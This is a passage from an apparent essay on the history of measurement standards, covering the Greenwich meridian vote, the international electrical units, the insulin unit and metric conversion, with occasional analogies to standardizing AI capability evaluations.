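On 13 October only France, Brazil and San Domingo (now the Dominican Republic) voted for neutrality.

Fleming then proposed a compromise, counting longitude from the other half of the same circle, 180 degrees from Greenwich in the Pacific. Otto Struve, the director of Russia's main observatory, had recommended this in 1880. Ships could have kept using their Greenwich tables with a simple adjustment, and the name of Greenwich would have disappeared even from British charts. The other British delegates opposed him. Adams said of the circle that "the one half is just as national as the other half", and the conference rejected the amendment.

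Juan Valera, the Spanish delegate, announced that his government would accept Greenwich in the hope that Britain and the United States would adopt the metric system, and said he believed Italy took a similar position. Rodgers ruled that weights and measures were outside the conference's business. General Richard Strachey of Britain still replied that his country had asked to join the Metre Convention after considering the opinions expressed at Rome, and that British law already allowed contracts in metric units. But the government gave no reason to expect that it would make them compulsory.

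The Spectator, a British weekly, reported on 18 October that the British had refused metric measures as "hopeless". Strachey was much more polite in the stenographic record, which is the better source. Britain joined the convention that year.

Lefaivre was not satisfied, and said that the only merit of Greenwich was the size of the commercial interests around it and that science was appearing as the "humble vassal of the powers of the day". He argued that science shouldn't be tied to power and riches, because they don't last. He also complained that the delegates at Rome had at least offered the metric system in return, while those at Washington were asking France to give up its meridian for nothing.

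The delegates then approved Greenwich by 21 votes to 1, with France and Brazil abstaining. The final count became 22 to 1 the next day, when the conference added the vote of El Salvador's delegate, who had been ill. San Domingo cast the only vote against. Its delegate later explained that his country had no interest in the matter and had voted on grounds of fairness once the French proposal failed. Each country had one vote, and the margin is only weak evidence of how strongly governments felt. Colombia's delegate, for example, was the superintendent of the United States Naval Observatory. But Germany, Russia, Italy and Austria-Hungary also voted for Greenwich.

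The conference departed from the Rome recommendations on two other points, both times choosing the option that was easier for the general public. The geodesists had wanted to count longitude eastward to 360 degrees, but the delegates voted 14 to 5, with six abstentions, to keep the sailors' practice of counting up to 180 degrees in each direction. The geodesists had also wanted the universal day to begin at noon in Greenwich, as the astronomers' day did. The conference chose midnight because a noon start would have changed the date in the middle of working hours in Europe. Adams said that the astronomers should give way because they were few and intelligent, and they moved the start of their day to midnight in 1925.

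### No time zones

The conference's universal day was an additional way of stating the time, for any purpose where people found it convenient. The resolution said that the universal day should not interfere with local or other standard time. The conference did not divide the world into 24 time zones, though people often credit it with doing so.

Several delegates wanted the conference to address local time as well. Fleming recommended 24 meridians one hour apart, and Allen presented a table of 24 zones with proposed names such as "Bosporus" and "Siam". Allen withdrew his proposal after Rutherfurd objected that the conference had no competence to define local time. Strachey suggested that countries keep local times that differed from Greenwich by a multiple of ten minutes, but withdrew the suggestion when nobody could agree on the wording. The Russian delegate said that governments had not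 studied the question.

The Ottoman delegate, Rustem Effendi, said his country would have to keep its own hours because most of its people worked in the fields and counted the hours from sunset. The timetable of Muslim prayers was also counted from sunset. Hours counted this way can't keep a fixed offset from Greenwich time, because sunset moves by up to three minutes from one day to the next.

Countries adopted time zones later, one at a time. Most European countries tied their clocks to Greenwich within about ten years, and the United States didn't make its railway time law until 1918.

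### France's long delay

The conference's resolutions were not binding. At the start, delegates from Spain, Sweden, Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, Mexico and Brazil all said that they could not commit their governments. They could only make recommendations, and each country then decided whether to adopt them.

France didn't adopt Greenwich time until 1911, and even then its law didn't mention Greenwich. The law set legal time as Paris mean time "retarded by 9 minutes and 21 seconds". This is the same as Greenwich time, because Paris is about 2 degrees and 20 minutes east of Greenwich and the Earth turns one degree in four minutes. In 1978 France replaced the phrase with Coordinated Universal Time, the atomic time scale that most of the world's clocks now follow.

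By 1911, at least, France cared more about the prime meridian's name than its location. A committee of the 1884 conference had come close to recognizing this. It was answering a letter from North Carolina, whose writer had noticed that the line runs through the French port of Le Havre and wanted to name it after the town. The committee recommended calling it simply "The Prime Meridian", with no place name. The conference accepted the committee's report, but the resolution sent to governments still described the line by the instrument at Greenwich. A neutral name would have been easy to adopt, although we can't know whether it would have been enough for France in 1884.

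Cruls was right that the measure would be incomplete without France, but the gap did less harm than he expected. Paris was always 9 minutes and 21 seconds ahead of Greenwich, so a railway clerk could convert Paris time to Greenwich time by subtraction. This made it easy for France to hold out and for everyone else to go ahead without it. Scores on two AI tests can seldom be converted by a fixed rule like this, so a country that kept its own test would probably cause more trouble.

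British naval supremacy ended in the twentieth century, but no other country tried to move the prime meridian, which by then was printed on everyone's charts. Janssen's prediction about rivals was wrong, as was Lefaivre's assumption that the meridian would last only as long as the power behind it.

In 1912 France called a conference in Paris because different observatories were giving slightly different times. This led after the First World War to the Bureau International de l'Heure, an international time bureau in Paris that compared the clocks. Nobody seems to have planned the bureau as compensation for the choice of Greenwich, but it gave France a role in running a system based on a British meridian, roughly as the Metre Convention had given Germany a say in running a French standard.

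The prime meridian has moved since the conference. Satellite receivers at Greenwich now show zero longitude about 100 metres east of the brass strip that marks the old meridian. The two differ because the Victorian telescope took its vertical from local gravity, which the Earth's uneven mass tilts slightly, while satellites orbit the Earth's centre of mass. Geodesists now define longitude by the agreed coordinates of hundreds of stations around the world, so no single observatory fixes the zero. This system is close to the list of observatories that Janssen proposed in 1884.

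## The electrical units, from 1861 to 1948

The diplomats of 1875 and 1884 chose among standards that people had used for generations, but telegraph engineers in the 1850s had no long-used electrical standards to choose from. They were laying undersea cables while physicists were still working out how to measure electricity, and they needed measurements before anyone could make good ones. The unit of resistance that British scientists issued in 1865 was more than 1% too small, and their successors changed its size three times, most recently in 1948.

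### Finding a broken cable

Resistance is a conductor's opposition to an electric current, and in a uniform wire it grows in proportion to length. This lets an engineer on shore locate a break in an undersea cable. Suppose the factory rated the cable at 3 units per kilometre, and the engineer measures 900 units to the break and calculates that it is 300 km out. If the factory's unit was 5% larger than the engineer's, the break is really at 286 km, and the repair ship will search 14 km too far away.

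Hunt's *Units and Standards* (2020) calls an agreed system of units crucial to building workable cables in the 1860s, but the industry had none. According to Jayson's *The Daniell Cell, Ohm’s Law and the Emergence of the International System* (2015), each telegraph company had its own resistance standard, and most engineers expressed voltage as a number of Daniell cells, the common battery of the day. One resistance standard was 25 feet of copper wire weighing 345 grains, which was unreliable because small impurities in copper change its resistance. Kind's *On the History of the Electrical Units in the International System* (1978) counted 15 units of resistance, 12 of voltage and 10 of current in use before the first international congress.

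### Mercury or mechanics

In 1860 Werner Siemens, whose German firm built telegraphs, proposed as a standard of resistance a column of pure mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section, at the temperature of melting ice. Mercury is easy to purify, and its resistance changes less with temperature than that of other pure metals. Any good laboratory could make its own standard.

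The British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee in 1861, with the engineer Fleeming Jenkin as secretary. The physicists William Thomson and James Clerk Maxwell led the work. They wanted a unit derived from length, mass and time, which physicists called an "absolute" unit. If the units of current and resistance both come from mechanics, a current *I* through a resistance *R* produces heat at a rate of exactly *I*²*R*. With Siemens's unit, every such calculation needs a conversion factor of about 0.94.

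An absolute unit is much harder to realize. One method, which Britain's National Physical Laboratory later used several times, spins a metal disc inside a coil. The same current *I* flows through the coil and through the resistor *R*. Each turn of the disc cuts a magnetic flux *MI*, where *M* depends only on the size and shape of the apparatus, so at *n* turns a second the disc generates a voltage of *nMI*. The experimenter adjusts the speed until this balances the voltage *IR* across the resistor. Then

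$$IR = nMI, \quad \text{so} \quad R = nM$$

The current cancels, so the resistance can be found from measurements of length and time. With an inductance *M* of 0.0001 henries and 10 turns a second, the resistance *R* is 0.001 ohms. The committee's own experiment used a coil spinning in the Earth's magnetic field, and every error in measuring the coil affected the result.

The natural absolute unit was far too small for engineering, so the committee defined the ohm as a thousand million of them. This made the British ohm about 5% larger than Siemens's unit, close enough to feel familiar. Grant and Thompson's *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867* describes how the committee considered the mercury column and various wire standards, suited its unit to telegraph engineers, and sold copies in the form of wire coils. By the early 1880s physicists had found that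 the coils' resistance was about 1.3% below the value the committee had aimed for.

### Paris, 1881

The first International Electrical Congress brought 250 delegates from 28 countries to Paris, including Siemens and Thomson. They adopted the British system for the definitions, which made the ohm 10<sup>9</sup> absolute units and the volt 10<sup>8</sup>. They chose Siemens's mercury column as the practical standard and left a commission to decide its length. In 1884 the commission settled on 106 cm and called the result the "legal ohm", although no government ever made it law.

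Each side could therefore claim half of the result. The historian Joseph O'Connell suggested that a universal system based on mechanical work let the British assert their nationalism tacitly. Simon Schaffer leans toward the same view but accepts that absolute units mattered to the physics of energy. Thomson had no general attachment to neutral standards, since he spoke against a neutral meridian in Washington three years later. But the British were promoting units based on the centimetre and the gram, French measures that their own shops didn't use.

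### Chicago, 1893

By the time of the Chicago congress, companies were building power stations and electrical machinery factories in many countries. The British and American national standards laboratories didn't open until 1899 and 1901, so an engineer often had nowhere to send a meter for checking. In *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units*, the American government's history of the subject, Silsbee (1949) explains that isolated laboratories needed instructions they could follow on their own.

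The delegates, from ten countries, defined three units. The international ohm was the resistance of a mercury column 106.3 cm long with a mass of 14.4521 grams. The ampere was the current that deposits 0.001118 grams of silver per second from a silver nitrate solution. The volt was 1/1.434 of the voltage of a Clark cell, a battery with a very steady voltage. The congress recommended that governments treat these as equal to the absolute units.

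That was one recipe too many. A volt is the voltage that drives one ampere through one ohm, so two of the units fix the third. Within five years new experiments put the Clark cell nearer to 1.4328 volts. Anyone who followed all three Chicago recipes would therefore have found that

$$V = \frac{1.434}{1.4328} \times IR \approx 1.0008 \times IR$$

which is Ohm's law with an error of 0.08% built in.

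Governments then made matters worse by legislating separately. The United States, Canada and Britain acted in 1894, France in 1896, Germany in 1898 and Austria in 1900. According to the Bureau of Standards' *Announcement of a Change in the Value of the International Volt* (1910), no two of them adopted exactly the same definitions. Germany, acting later, used the better figure for the Clark cell, so a voltmeter that read 100 volts when calibrated there would have read 100.08 if calibrated in the United States. The Bureau thought the differences too small to matter commercially, but national laboratories had to correct for them when comparing standard lamps, because lamps run at the same nominal current in different countries would otherwise have carried different currents.

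A worse flaw in the silver recipe was the filter paper that most countries' official instructions required around one electrode to catch loose particles. Later work showed that the paper altered the solution and made the silver deposit about 0.015% too heavy. Laboratories that followed the law exactly therefore got the wrong value, and in practice most of them measured current with a standard cell and a resistor instead.

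### London, 1908

The London conference dealt with the contradiction by separating the names. "Ohm" now meant the absolute unit, and "international ohm" meant the mercury column, which the delegates called sufficiently near the absolute unit for measurement and legislation. They also cut the recipes from three to two. Everyone agreed that the ohm should be one of them, and the conference chose the ampere as the other after an argument that, Silsbee writes, "waxed violent". Supporters of the ampere liked the apparent simplicity of weighing silver. Their opponents pointed out that laboratories would keep the unit with a standard cell anyway, so defining the volt directly would save a step.

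When Lord Rayleigh, who presided, put the mercury ohm to the vote, he wondered aloud whether it was "a fifth wheel to the coach", since absolute measurements had become so good. He said he only wished to liberate his conscience, and the motion passed. The delegates also couldn't agree on how to do the silver experiment, and a majority kept the old round figure for silver because they expected any error to be slight.

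A small group of experimenters took up the questions that the London conference had left open. In April 1910 one scientist each from the German, British and French laboratories brought their standard resistors and cells to Washington, where they joined two Americans at the Bureau of Standards. Four American engineering and lighting societies each paid $500 towards the visitors' expenses. The British and German ohms differed by only 10 parts per million, so the group recommended the average. It also tested 104 of the new Weston cells and set their voltage at 1.0183 volts. The scientists took the common values back to their national laboratories, and on 1 January 1911 the United States changed its volt by about 0.08%. The Bureau warned users that some instruments would need slight adjustment. Working in one laboratory for seven weeks, the group had produced the uniform units that three congresses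 had failed to deliver, although nobody ever officially adopted a complete specification for the silver experiment.

### The size of the gap

The mercury ohm still differed from the absolute ohm, and experimenters measured the difference properly only in the 1930s. In 1946 the international committee that supervises the BIPM set one international ohm equal to 1.00049 absolute ohms. Working backwards from that ratio gives the true size of each earlier unit.

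| Unit | Equivalent mercury column | Difference from the absolute ohm |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens's unit, 1860 | 100 cm | −5.9% |
| British Association coils, 1865 | about 104.9 cm | −1.3% |
| "Legal ohm", 1884 | 106 cm | −0.23% |
| International ohm, 1893 | 106.3 cm | +0.05% |
| Absolute ohm, 1948 | about 106.25 cm | 0 |

For an instrument calibrated in international ohms and reading 1,000, the sum is

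$$1{,}000 \times 1.00049 = 1{,}000.49 \text{ absolute ohms}$$

A workshop meter accurate to 1% has a tolerance of 10 ohms at that reading, twenty times the error.

The national copies of the ohm drifted, as the kilogram prototypes did. Hardly anyone used mercury columns after 1911, because it was easier for a laboratory to keep a set of wire coils and assume that their average stayed constant. When Germany and Britain went back to mercury, each concluded that its ohm had grown by about 30 parts per million. The French laboratory had to cut its ohm by 69.5 parts per million in 1935. These drifts were much smaller than the difference of 490 parts per million between the international ohm and the absolute one, but they show the weakness of checking objects only against similar objects.

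In 1946, two calculations suggested that the American ohm had grown since 1939, one by 7.5 parts per million and the other by 8. The figures agreed only by coincidence. One depended on a drift that BIPM staff had wrongly assumed in their own coils, and the other on British coils that proved unstable. After the British laboratory switched to better coils, the estimated change in the American ohm fell to 0.9 parts per million.

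### Nineteen years to change

By the late 1920s, most of the reasons for having recipes no longer applied. A laboratory in San Francisco could mail a resistor to Washington for testing at a tiny fraction of the cost of setting up a mercury column. Scientists had also discovered isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses. Silver has two, so the weight of a deposit could depend on which one settled faster. Above all, researchers were using electrical methods to measure heat and the constants of physics, and they continually had to correct for the mismatch with mechanical units. The National Bureau of Standards' *Extension and Dissemination of the Electrical and Magnetic Units* gives the closer connection between physical constants as the reason for the change.

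The members of the Metre Convention had added electricity to the BIPM's duties in 1921, so the reformers could take their case there. In 1928 American and British committees asked for absolute units. The British committee wanted them at once, warning that "the difficulties involved will increase with each year of delay". The German laboratory feared the inconvenience. It proposed defining the units in absolute terms but keeping their existing sizes by writing the measured ratio into the definition, much as the French had kept their metre bar after learning that it did not match the Earth-based length it was meant to represent. Under the German proposal, existing instruments could have stayed as they were, but the equations of physics would have permanently carried an odd factor.

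The international committee chose absolute units in 1929, and the CGPM confirmed this in 1933, hoping to make the change in 1935. The measurements weren't ready, so the committee moved the date to 1940, but the war delayed the change again. The new units took effect on 1 January 1948. In the United States, calibration certificates gave values in both the old and new units throughout 1947 and 1948. The country needed no new law, because the loosely worded act of 1894 had named both sets of units as equivalent.

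### A failure, or a good provisional standard

Kershaw (2007), in *The international electrical units*, asks whether the units of 1893 were a failure in standardization. Kershaw accepts that they had theoretical and technical flaws and that countries adopted them inconsistently, but also calls them a major step forward and asks whether they were adequate for the engineering, commerce and science of the time. The evidence above suggests that they served engineers and traders well, since few of their instruments could detect the errors. Physicists had more reason to complain and led the campaign for change.

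The historian Daniel Mitchell puts the critical phase earlier, between 1863 and 1881, when British physicists joined the scales for separate quantities into one system and won international approval for it. If so, the recipes of 1893 look like a temporary way to put into practice a system whose definitions were already sound. This seems the better reading of the ohm, because its definition as 10<sup>9</sup> absolute units lasted from the 1860s to 1948 and only its realization changed. It fits the volt less well, because from 1898 until the end of 1910 Germany and the other countries gave different values to the same cell.

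Waiting for a better measurement would have left engineers without a common unit for decades. Experimenters couldn't measure the absolute ohm to within a few parts in 100,000 until the 1930s, half a century after the first power stations. An engineer who mistook a Siemens unit for a British one was wrong by about 5%, a hundred times the error that the 1948 change removed.

The corrections caused fairly little trouble, because they shrank as the number of instruments grew. The ohm rose by about 1% in 1884 and 0.3% in 1893, then fell by 0.05% in 1948. Only people whose instruments were precise enough to detect a change had to adjust, and by 1948 they were mostly specialists who could read a conversion factor on a certificate. The avoidable trouble came from the Chicago congress's claim that the recipes and the theory were equivalent. Governments wrote that claim into law, with figures that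 were out of date within five years. The congress could have adopted the London names, "ohm" and "international ohm", just as easily in 1893.

Each correction also had a target, because Siemens's supporters and Thomson's agreed after 1881 on the definition of a perfect ohm, even though they could dispute the best material for a standard. Better experiments moved everyone towards that value. Regulators who set an early threshold for an AI system have no agreed value to correct it towards.

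## The insulin unit, from 1922 to the present

When doctors began treating diabetes with insulin in 1922, they had no definition to aim at, unlike the physicists who corrected the ohm. Nobody knew what insulin was chemically, and the only way to detect it was to inject it and observe the effect. Its strength was a test-defined quantity, one with no meaning apart from the procedure that measures it. Even so, countries agreed on a unit of insulin within about three years, and doctors still prescribe in it.

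### Why nobody could weigh early insulin

Insulin is a hormone from the pancreas that lowers blood sugar. On 11 January 1922, doctors in Toronto gave 15 millilitres of a pancreas extract to Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old with severe diabetes, and his blood sugar fell from 440 to 320 milligrams per decilitre. Twelve days later he received a purer extract, made by the biochemist James Collip, and his blood sugar fell from 520 to 120, according to the review *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*. Sinding (2007), in *Naissance d’une biopolitique des médicaments*, puts the second dose at only 5 millilitres. Doctors could therefore learn very little about an extract's strength from its volume.

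Doctors could not measure insulin doses reliably by weight, because most of each extract was something other than insulin. George Walden, a chemist at the American drug company Eli Lilly, found a purification method that made the product 10 to 100 times purer than the best earlier preparation, so a milligram could contain as much hormone as 100 milligrams of the old kind. The scales of the time also weren't accurate enough for such small amounts, according to *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use*. Guessing the dose was dangerous, since too much insulin causes convulsions and can kill.

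Collip had noticed that the extract also lowered the blood sugar of healthy rabbits, and that they had convulsions when it fell far enough. The University of Toronto had patented insulin and set up an Insulin Committee to control its quality. The committee used rabbits to measure its strength. One unit was the amount that brought the blood sugar of a 2 kg rabbit down to 0.045% within four hours and caused symptoms.

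Rabbits were poor instruments for measuring insulin because they differed in how readily and how soon they convulsed. The committee specified their weight, required a 24-hour fast before the injection, and told testers to measure blood sugar after one and a half, three and five hours, but Toronto and Lilly still got different results.

The size of the unit changed too. Some patients needed less than one unit, so in December 1922 the committee adopted a "clinical unit" of one fifth of the original, and later changed it to one third. A patient who needed three of the original units a day would have taken 15 clinical units and then 9, for the same amount of insulin. Meanwhile, the committee discovered that Lilly had been using one fourth of the original unit, so 20 of Lilly's units contained as much insulin as 25 of Toronto's one-fifth units.

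Lilly's research director, Clowes, said that insulin might weaken in storage, and that doctors complained when it was weak but not when it was strong. The committee made him change the unit. The British then had to change theirs too and alter their bottling at considerable cost.

The British physiologist Henry Dale later described this period as chaos. Sinding objects that historians have repeated the word uncritically, and shows that doctors and patients were important to the testing. Patients weighed their food, checked their urine for sugar and wrote to the discoverers when a new batch seemed different. Doctors measured how many more grams of carbohydrate a patient could eat for each unit injected. Clowes trusted these reports more than animal tests. The reports were probably good at catching a bad batch, but they couldn't show whether a unit in Boston was the same as a unit in London.

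### Dale's dried sample

Paul Ehrlich had solved a similar problem in Germany in the 1890s. Diphtheria antitoxin came from the blood of immunized horses, and batches varied greatly in strength. *Applying the science of measurement to biology* describes how Ehrlich found that he could measure a batch accurately only by comparing it with a standard serum. Dale considered himself Ehrlich's heir in this. In 1921 he had worked on the antitoxin standard with Thorvald Madsen, a Dane who was organizing drug standards for the League of Nations. Madsen put insulin on the agenda for 1923.

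The League's committee met in Edinburgh that July. It accepted Toronto's rabbit definition, with the clinical unit at one third of the original, and asked the National Institute for Medical Research in London, where Dale worked, to prepare a stable dry powder. Five drug companies supplied the insulin. The powder contained 8.4 to 8.8 units per milligram, but the Toronto committee recommended a value of 8 to the League's conference in Geneva in 1925. The League published the definition and an account of the powder in *The Biological standardisation of insulin* (1926).

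From then on, one unit was the activity of an eighth of a milligram of the London powder. Rounding down from 8.4–8.8 units per milligram to 8 made the new unit 5% to 10% larger than the rabbit unit it replaced. The conference was choosing how large the unit would be, so this wasn't really an error.

Dale compared the powder to a currency. Any country could have a share of it, and each laboratory could test its own insulin against it with whatever animal and method it trusted. Agreement probably came so quickly in part because Dale's scheme, unlike the electrical recipes of 1893, required no laboratory to give up its method. It also helped that no country had an older insulin unit to defend, and that Toronto could use its patent to discipline manufacturers.

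### Why the ratio agrees when the readings don't

Suppose laboratories in London and Copenhagen test the same new batch of insulin, and Copenhagen's rabbits are less sensitive. Each laboratory finds the dose that lowers a rabbit's blood sugar to 0.045%, first with the standard powder and then with the new batch. The numbers are invented.

| | London | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of standard needed | 0.30 mg | 0.45 mg |
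| Dose of new batch needed | 0.20 mg | 0.30 mg |
| Strength of new batch from the rabbits alone | 15 units/mg | 10 units/mg |
| Standard dose divided by new-batch dose | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Strength of new batch against the standard | 12 units/mg | 12 units/mg |

Under the old definition, the required dose is always three clinical units, so London gets 3/0.20 = 15 units per milligram and Copenhagen gets 3/0.30 = 10. When they compare the new batch with the standard, both laboratories find it 1.5 times as strong. The standard has 8 units per milligram by definition, so the batch has 12.

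In general, let *s* be the number of units that a laboratory's rabbits need, and *c* the number of units per milligram of a preparation. The dose needed is *s*/*c*, so

$$\frac{D_{\text{standard}}}{D_{\text{new}}} = \frac{s/c_{\text{standard}}}{s/c_{\text{new}}} = \frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{standard}}}$$

The rabbits' sensitivity *s* cancels, along with the effects of their diet and the laboratory's way of measuring sugar, as long as these affect both preparations equally.

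Chance differences between individual rabbits don't cancel, so testers use many animals and give each one both preparations. *Progress towards the Replacement of the Rabbit Blood Sugar Test* describes the American version, in which at least 24 rabbits receive either the standard or the test sample and swap two to six days later. In *A comparison of three methods for the assay of commercial insulin preparations*, a test with 32 rabbits still had a standard error of about 13%. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of animals, so reducing it to 5% would take about 216 rabbits.

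AI testers could copy this design by running a fixed older model beside each new one, with the same prompts and tools. If one institute's set-up makes every model solve a fifth fewer tasks than another's, the ratio between the two models' scores stays the same. A saved model is also a better reference than a powder in one respect, since testers can copy it exactly and never use it up.

### Replacing the powder

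Each insulin test uses up some of the standard, so laboratories have had to replace it several times. Before the old preparation runs out, they test the new one against it and assign the new one a number of units per milligram, chosen to keep the effect of one unit the same. Twenty laboratories compared the fourth standard with the third (Bangham and Mussett, 1959, *The Fourth International Standard for Insulin*). The fourth was a mixture of ox and pig insulin with 24 units per milligram, three times as many as the powder of 1925, because manufacturers had learned to purify insulin. The weight of one unit therefore fell from 0.125 mg to about 0.042 mg.

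A standard could also weaken in storage, which is hard to detect for the same reason that nobody could tell whether the prototype kilogram had lost mass. In *Stability of the 4th International Standard for Insulin* (1975), Storring, Greaves and colleagues compared ampoules of the standard that had been stored warm with ampoules from the freezer. After 14 years at 37 °C, the ampoules had about 66% of the activity of the frozen ones, a loss of about 3% a year. After 12 years at 20 °C, they had about 96%, a loss of roughly 0.4% a year. Extending this trend to −20 °C, Storring and colleagues estimated that the frozen standard would keep at least 99.93% of its activity for 20 years. The estimate assumes that insulin breaks down in the same way in a freezer as in a warm room.

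Matching each new standard to the old one adds some error. In the 1980s, 23 laboratories tested a new standard for human insulin against the fourth standard, using mice and rabbits. They found 26.0 units per milligram, with a 95% range of 25.5 to 26.4, or an uncertainty of about 2% (NIBSC, *Insulin, Human*, 2010). If all four replacements up to then were equally precise, their errors would combine to about 4%, and the earlier ones were probably less precise. Sinding says that the value of the unit stayed the same at every renewal. That was certainly the intention, but the unit could have drifted by several per cent without anyone noticing. Doctors adjust the dose to each patient, so a slow drift of this size would have done little harm.

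### From rabbits to chemistry

The World Health Organization (WHO) took over the League of Nations' work on biological standards after the Second World War. Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC) develops and distributes more than 90% of the WHO's reference materials for medicines such as vaccines and hormones, which laboratories often can't measure by chemistry alone.

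Manufacturers made insulin purer over time, and by the 1980s patients were taking highly purified insulin from a single species. The existing standard, a mixture of ox and pig insulin, no longer resembled the products it was used to measure. In 1986 the WHO replaced it with separate standards for human, pig and ox insulin (Bristow, Gaines Das and Bangham, 1988, *World Health Organization International Standards for highly purified human, porcine and bovine insulins*).

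The human standard still took its value from animals. The WHO (2019) wanted its replacement to have a value based on mass, because chemists by then knew exactly what molecule they were measuring. The current standard is an ampoule of pure human insulin made with genetically engineered cells. NIBSC's *2nd International Standard for insulin, human* (2019) gives its content as 9.19 mg, with an uncertainty of about 0.5%. Chemists got this figure by mass balance, weighing a sample and subtracting the water, salts and other impurities in it. One unit is now 0.0347 mg of pure insulin. Under the 1986 standard it was 0.03846 mg, probably because that standard's crystals contained water.

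By this conversion each ampoule holds 264.8 units. Laboratories also used antibodies that bind to insulin to measure the ampoule's contents against an older reference preparation, and got 267.1 units. The two figures differ by less than 1%, so the unit defined by weight agreed well with the older one. National metrology institutes have also compared their measurements of the mass of an insulin-like protein, in what the BIPM calls a key comparison.

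The change to mass means that chemists can in principle make the next standard without testing it against the last one. This took almost a century and depended on learning insulin's structure and producing it pure. Many biological medicines haven't reached this point. NIBSC's *New standards established at WHO Expert Committee on Biological Standardisation April meeting* (2026) records that in April 2026 the WHO adopted its seventh standard for the clotting protein factor VIII in plasma and its fifth for whole-cell whooping cough vaccine. AI evaluation has no natural unit either, so evaluators should probably expect to keep testing each new standard against the last for some time.

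### When the two samples act differently

The ratio is valid only if the sample behaves like a stronger or weaker solution of the standard. If a batch looks 1.5 times as strong as the standard at a low dose and 1.2 times as strong at a high dose, it has no single strength. The American rabbit test uses two doses of each preparation partly to check for this.

The heated samples in Storring's study may be an example. The sample kept at 37 °C had 62% of the standard's activity in mice but 70% in rabbits. Storring and colleagues judged the results consistent and averaged them to 66%, but the 95% ranges for the two methods, 59–65% and 67–74%, don't overlap. Partly broken-down insulin may act differently in the two species. Differences between laboratories may also explain the gap, because the only laboratory that used both methods found a smaller one, 62% against 67%.

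Rabbits can also develop antibodies to human insulin after several injections. If the antibodies block the test sample more than the standard, the sample will look too weak, the manufacturer will put too much in each vial, and patients will get an overdose.

Hospital laboratories that measure insulin in patients' blood need a standard that behaves in their equipment as patients' samples do, a property called commutability. NIBSC could assess this in 14 laboratories, and the current standard passed in only 8 of them, compared with 7 for the preparation it replaced. NIBSC therefore advises manufacturers of test kits to check the standard with their own method.

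The measured ratio between two AI models can also depend on the tools they are given. Suppose a new model solves twice as many cyber tasks as the reference model when both have simple tools, but four times as many when both have better tools, because only the new model can use them well. Two institutes with different tools would then get different ratios, even though both had tested the models side by side. Testers could check for this by running both models in two set-ups, much as the rabbit test uses two doses. They would also have to test old and new task sets together before too many of the old questions leaked, as insulin laboratories compare old and new standards before the old one runs out.

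## The metric system in Britain and the United States

When laboratories replaced an insulin standard, they kept the unit the same size, so doctors could keep prescribing as before. Moving from yards to metres, by contrast, requires everyone in a country to change their tools, drawings and habits. Britain and the United States both belong to the Metre Convention, but Britain began to change in 1965 and stopped partway, and Americans still buy meat by the pound.

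### Why nobody wants to go first

A workshop that uses inches has gauges, drawings and spare parts in inches, and staff who think in inches. Economists call this the installed base. The workshop would have to pay for a change to metric immediately, but it would get most of the benefit, such as keeping one stock of bolts instead of two, only after its suppliers and customers had changed too.

Suppose the change costs each firm 100, once, and saves it 5 a year from the time when most of its trading partners have changed. If firms discount the future at 4% a year, a permanent saving of 5 a year is worth 5/0.04 = 125. If every firm changed tomorrow, each would be 25 better off. But if a firm's partners take *t* years, the value of changing before them is

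$$\frac{125}{1.04^{t}} - 100$$

and the value of waiting until they have changed is 25/1.04<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Years until most partners have changed | Value of going first | Value of waiting for them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 20.5 |
| 10 | −15.6 | 16.9 |

Each firm does better by waiting unless all the firms switch together, and a firm that goes first loses money if its partners take more than about 5.7 years to follow. So each firm waits, and none of them gains. This is lock-in, the persistence of a standard because changing it costs each user more than that user alone would gain. Unlike the two countries choosing between AI tests, these firms already share a standard and can't easily leave it. Railways have the same problem. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a line seldom changes the width of its track unless its neighbours do,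 which adds the cost of coordination to the cost of moving the rails.

A government can break the deadlock by setting a date that everyone believes, which puts every firm in the top row. The cost of switching can also fall when machines wear out and firms have to replace them anyway. Manufacturers that sell mostly to metric countries don't need a push because they already have metric partners.

### Decimal metres and decimal hours

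Revolutionary France decimalized both length and the time of day. A law of November 1793 divided the day into 10 hours of 100 minutes, each of 100 seconds, so a decimal hour lasted 2 hours and 24 minutes. Officials had to use decimal time from September 1794. In April 1795, the law that gave the gram and the litre their names also suspended decimal time indefinitely.

The metre survived, but in 1812 Napoleon's government let shopkeepers go back to versions of the old units, and France didn't make metric units compulsory again until 1840.

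The French kept metric lengths and weights but dropped decimal time, most likely because they already agreed about time. Lengths and weights had differed from town to town, so a merchant who traded between towns gained from any common system. But everyone already divided the day into 24 hours. Decimal hours would have made some sums easier, but people would have had to replace or alter every clock and watch in the country.

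### The United States sets no date

Congress made metric units legal in 1866 and supplied each state with a set of metric weights and measures, according to *The United States and the Metric System* (1997), published by NIST, the American national metrology institute. For a time, American officials tried to keep their yard equal to the British one. The US Metric Association says they gave this up in 1893 and defined the yard from the international metre instead. The yard's length stayed almost exactly the same, so shoppers had no reason to notice.

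Britain's decision to go metric in 1965 worried American officials, and in 1968 Congress ordered a three-year study. The study recommended a planned move to mainly metric units over ten years. Congress passed the Metric Conversion Act in December 1975 but left out the ten-year period. The act, Public Law 94-168, created a US Metric Board with "no compulsory powers". President Ford stressed when he signed it that conversion would be completely voluntary.

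In 1978 the GAO, Congress's auditor, explained that the board's role was to help sectors that chose to convert, not to advocate conversion. The GAO also found too little evidence to support or refute the common belief that conversion was inevitable. That belief matters a lot in the model above, since a firm that doubts its partners will ever convert has no reason to do so itself. In 1981 the board told Congress that it lacked the clear mandate it needed. The government closed the board in 1982, partly to save money.

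Congress tried again in 1988, naming the metric system the preferred system for American trade and telling federal agencies to use it in their purchasing by the end of 1992, with some exceptions. Private firms could choose whether to switch. Under NIST's *Metric Policy*, a page updated in 2025, individual companies and people still decide whether and how fast to do so.

American carmakers, computer firms and drug companies use metric units widely, as the model predicts for industries with foreign partners. Most other firms had less reason to change because they sold mainly to one another. NIST adds that the country was isolated and that its main early trading partner, England, wasn't metric either. Later, according to NIST, the United States became strong enough in world trade to sell goods made in its own units. Because the American market was so large, Canada's planners accepted that their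 own pace of conversion would depend on what the United States did.

### Britain's voluntary programme

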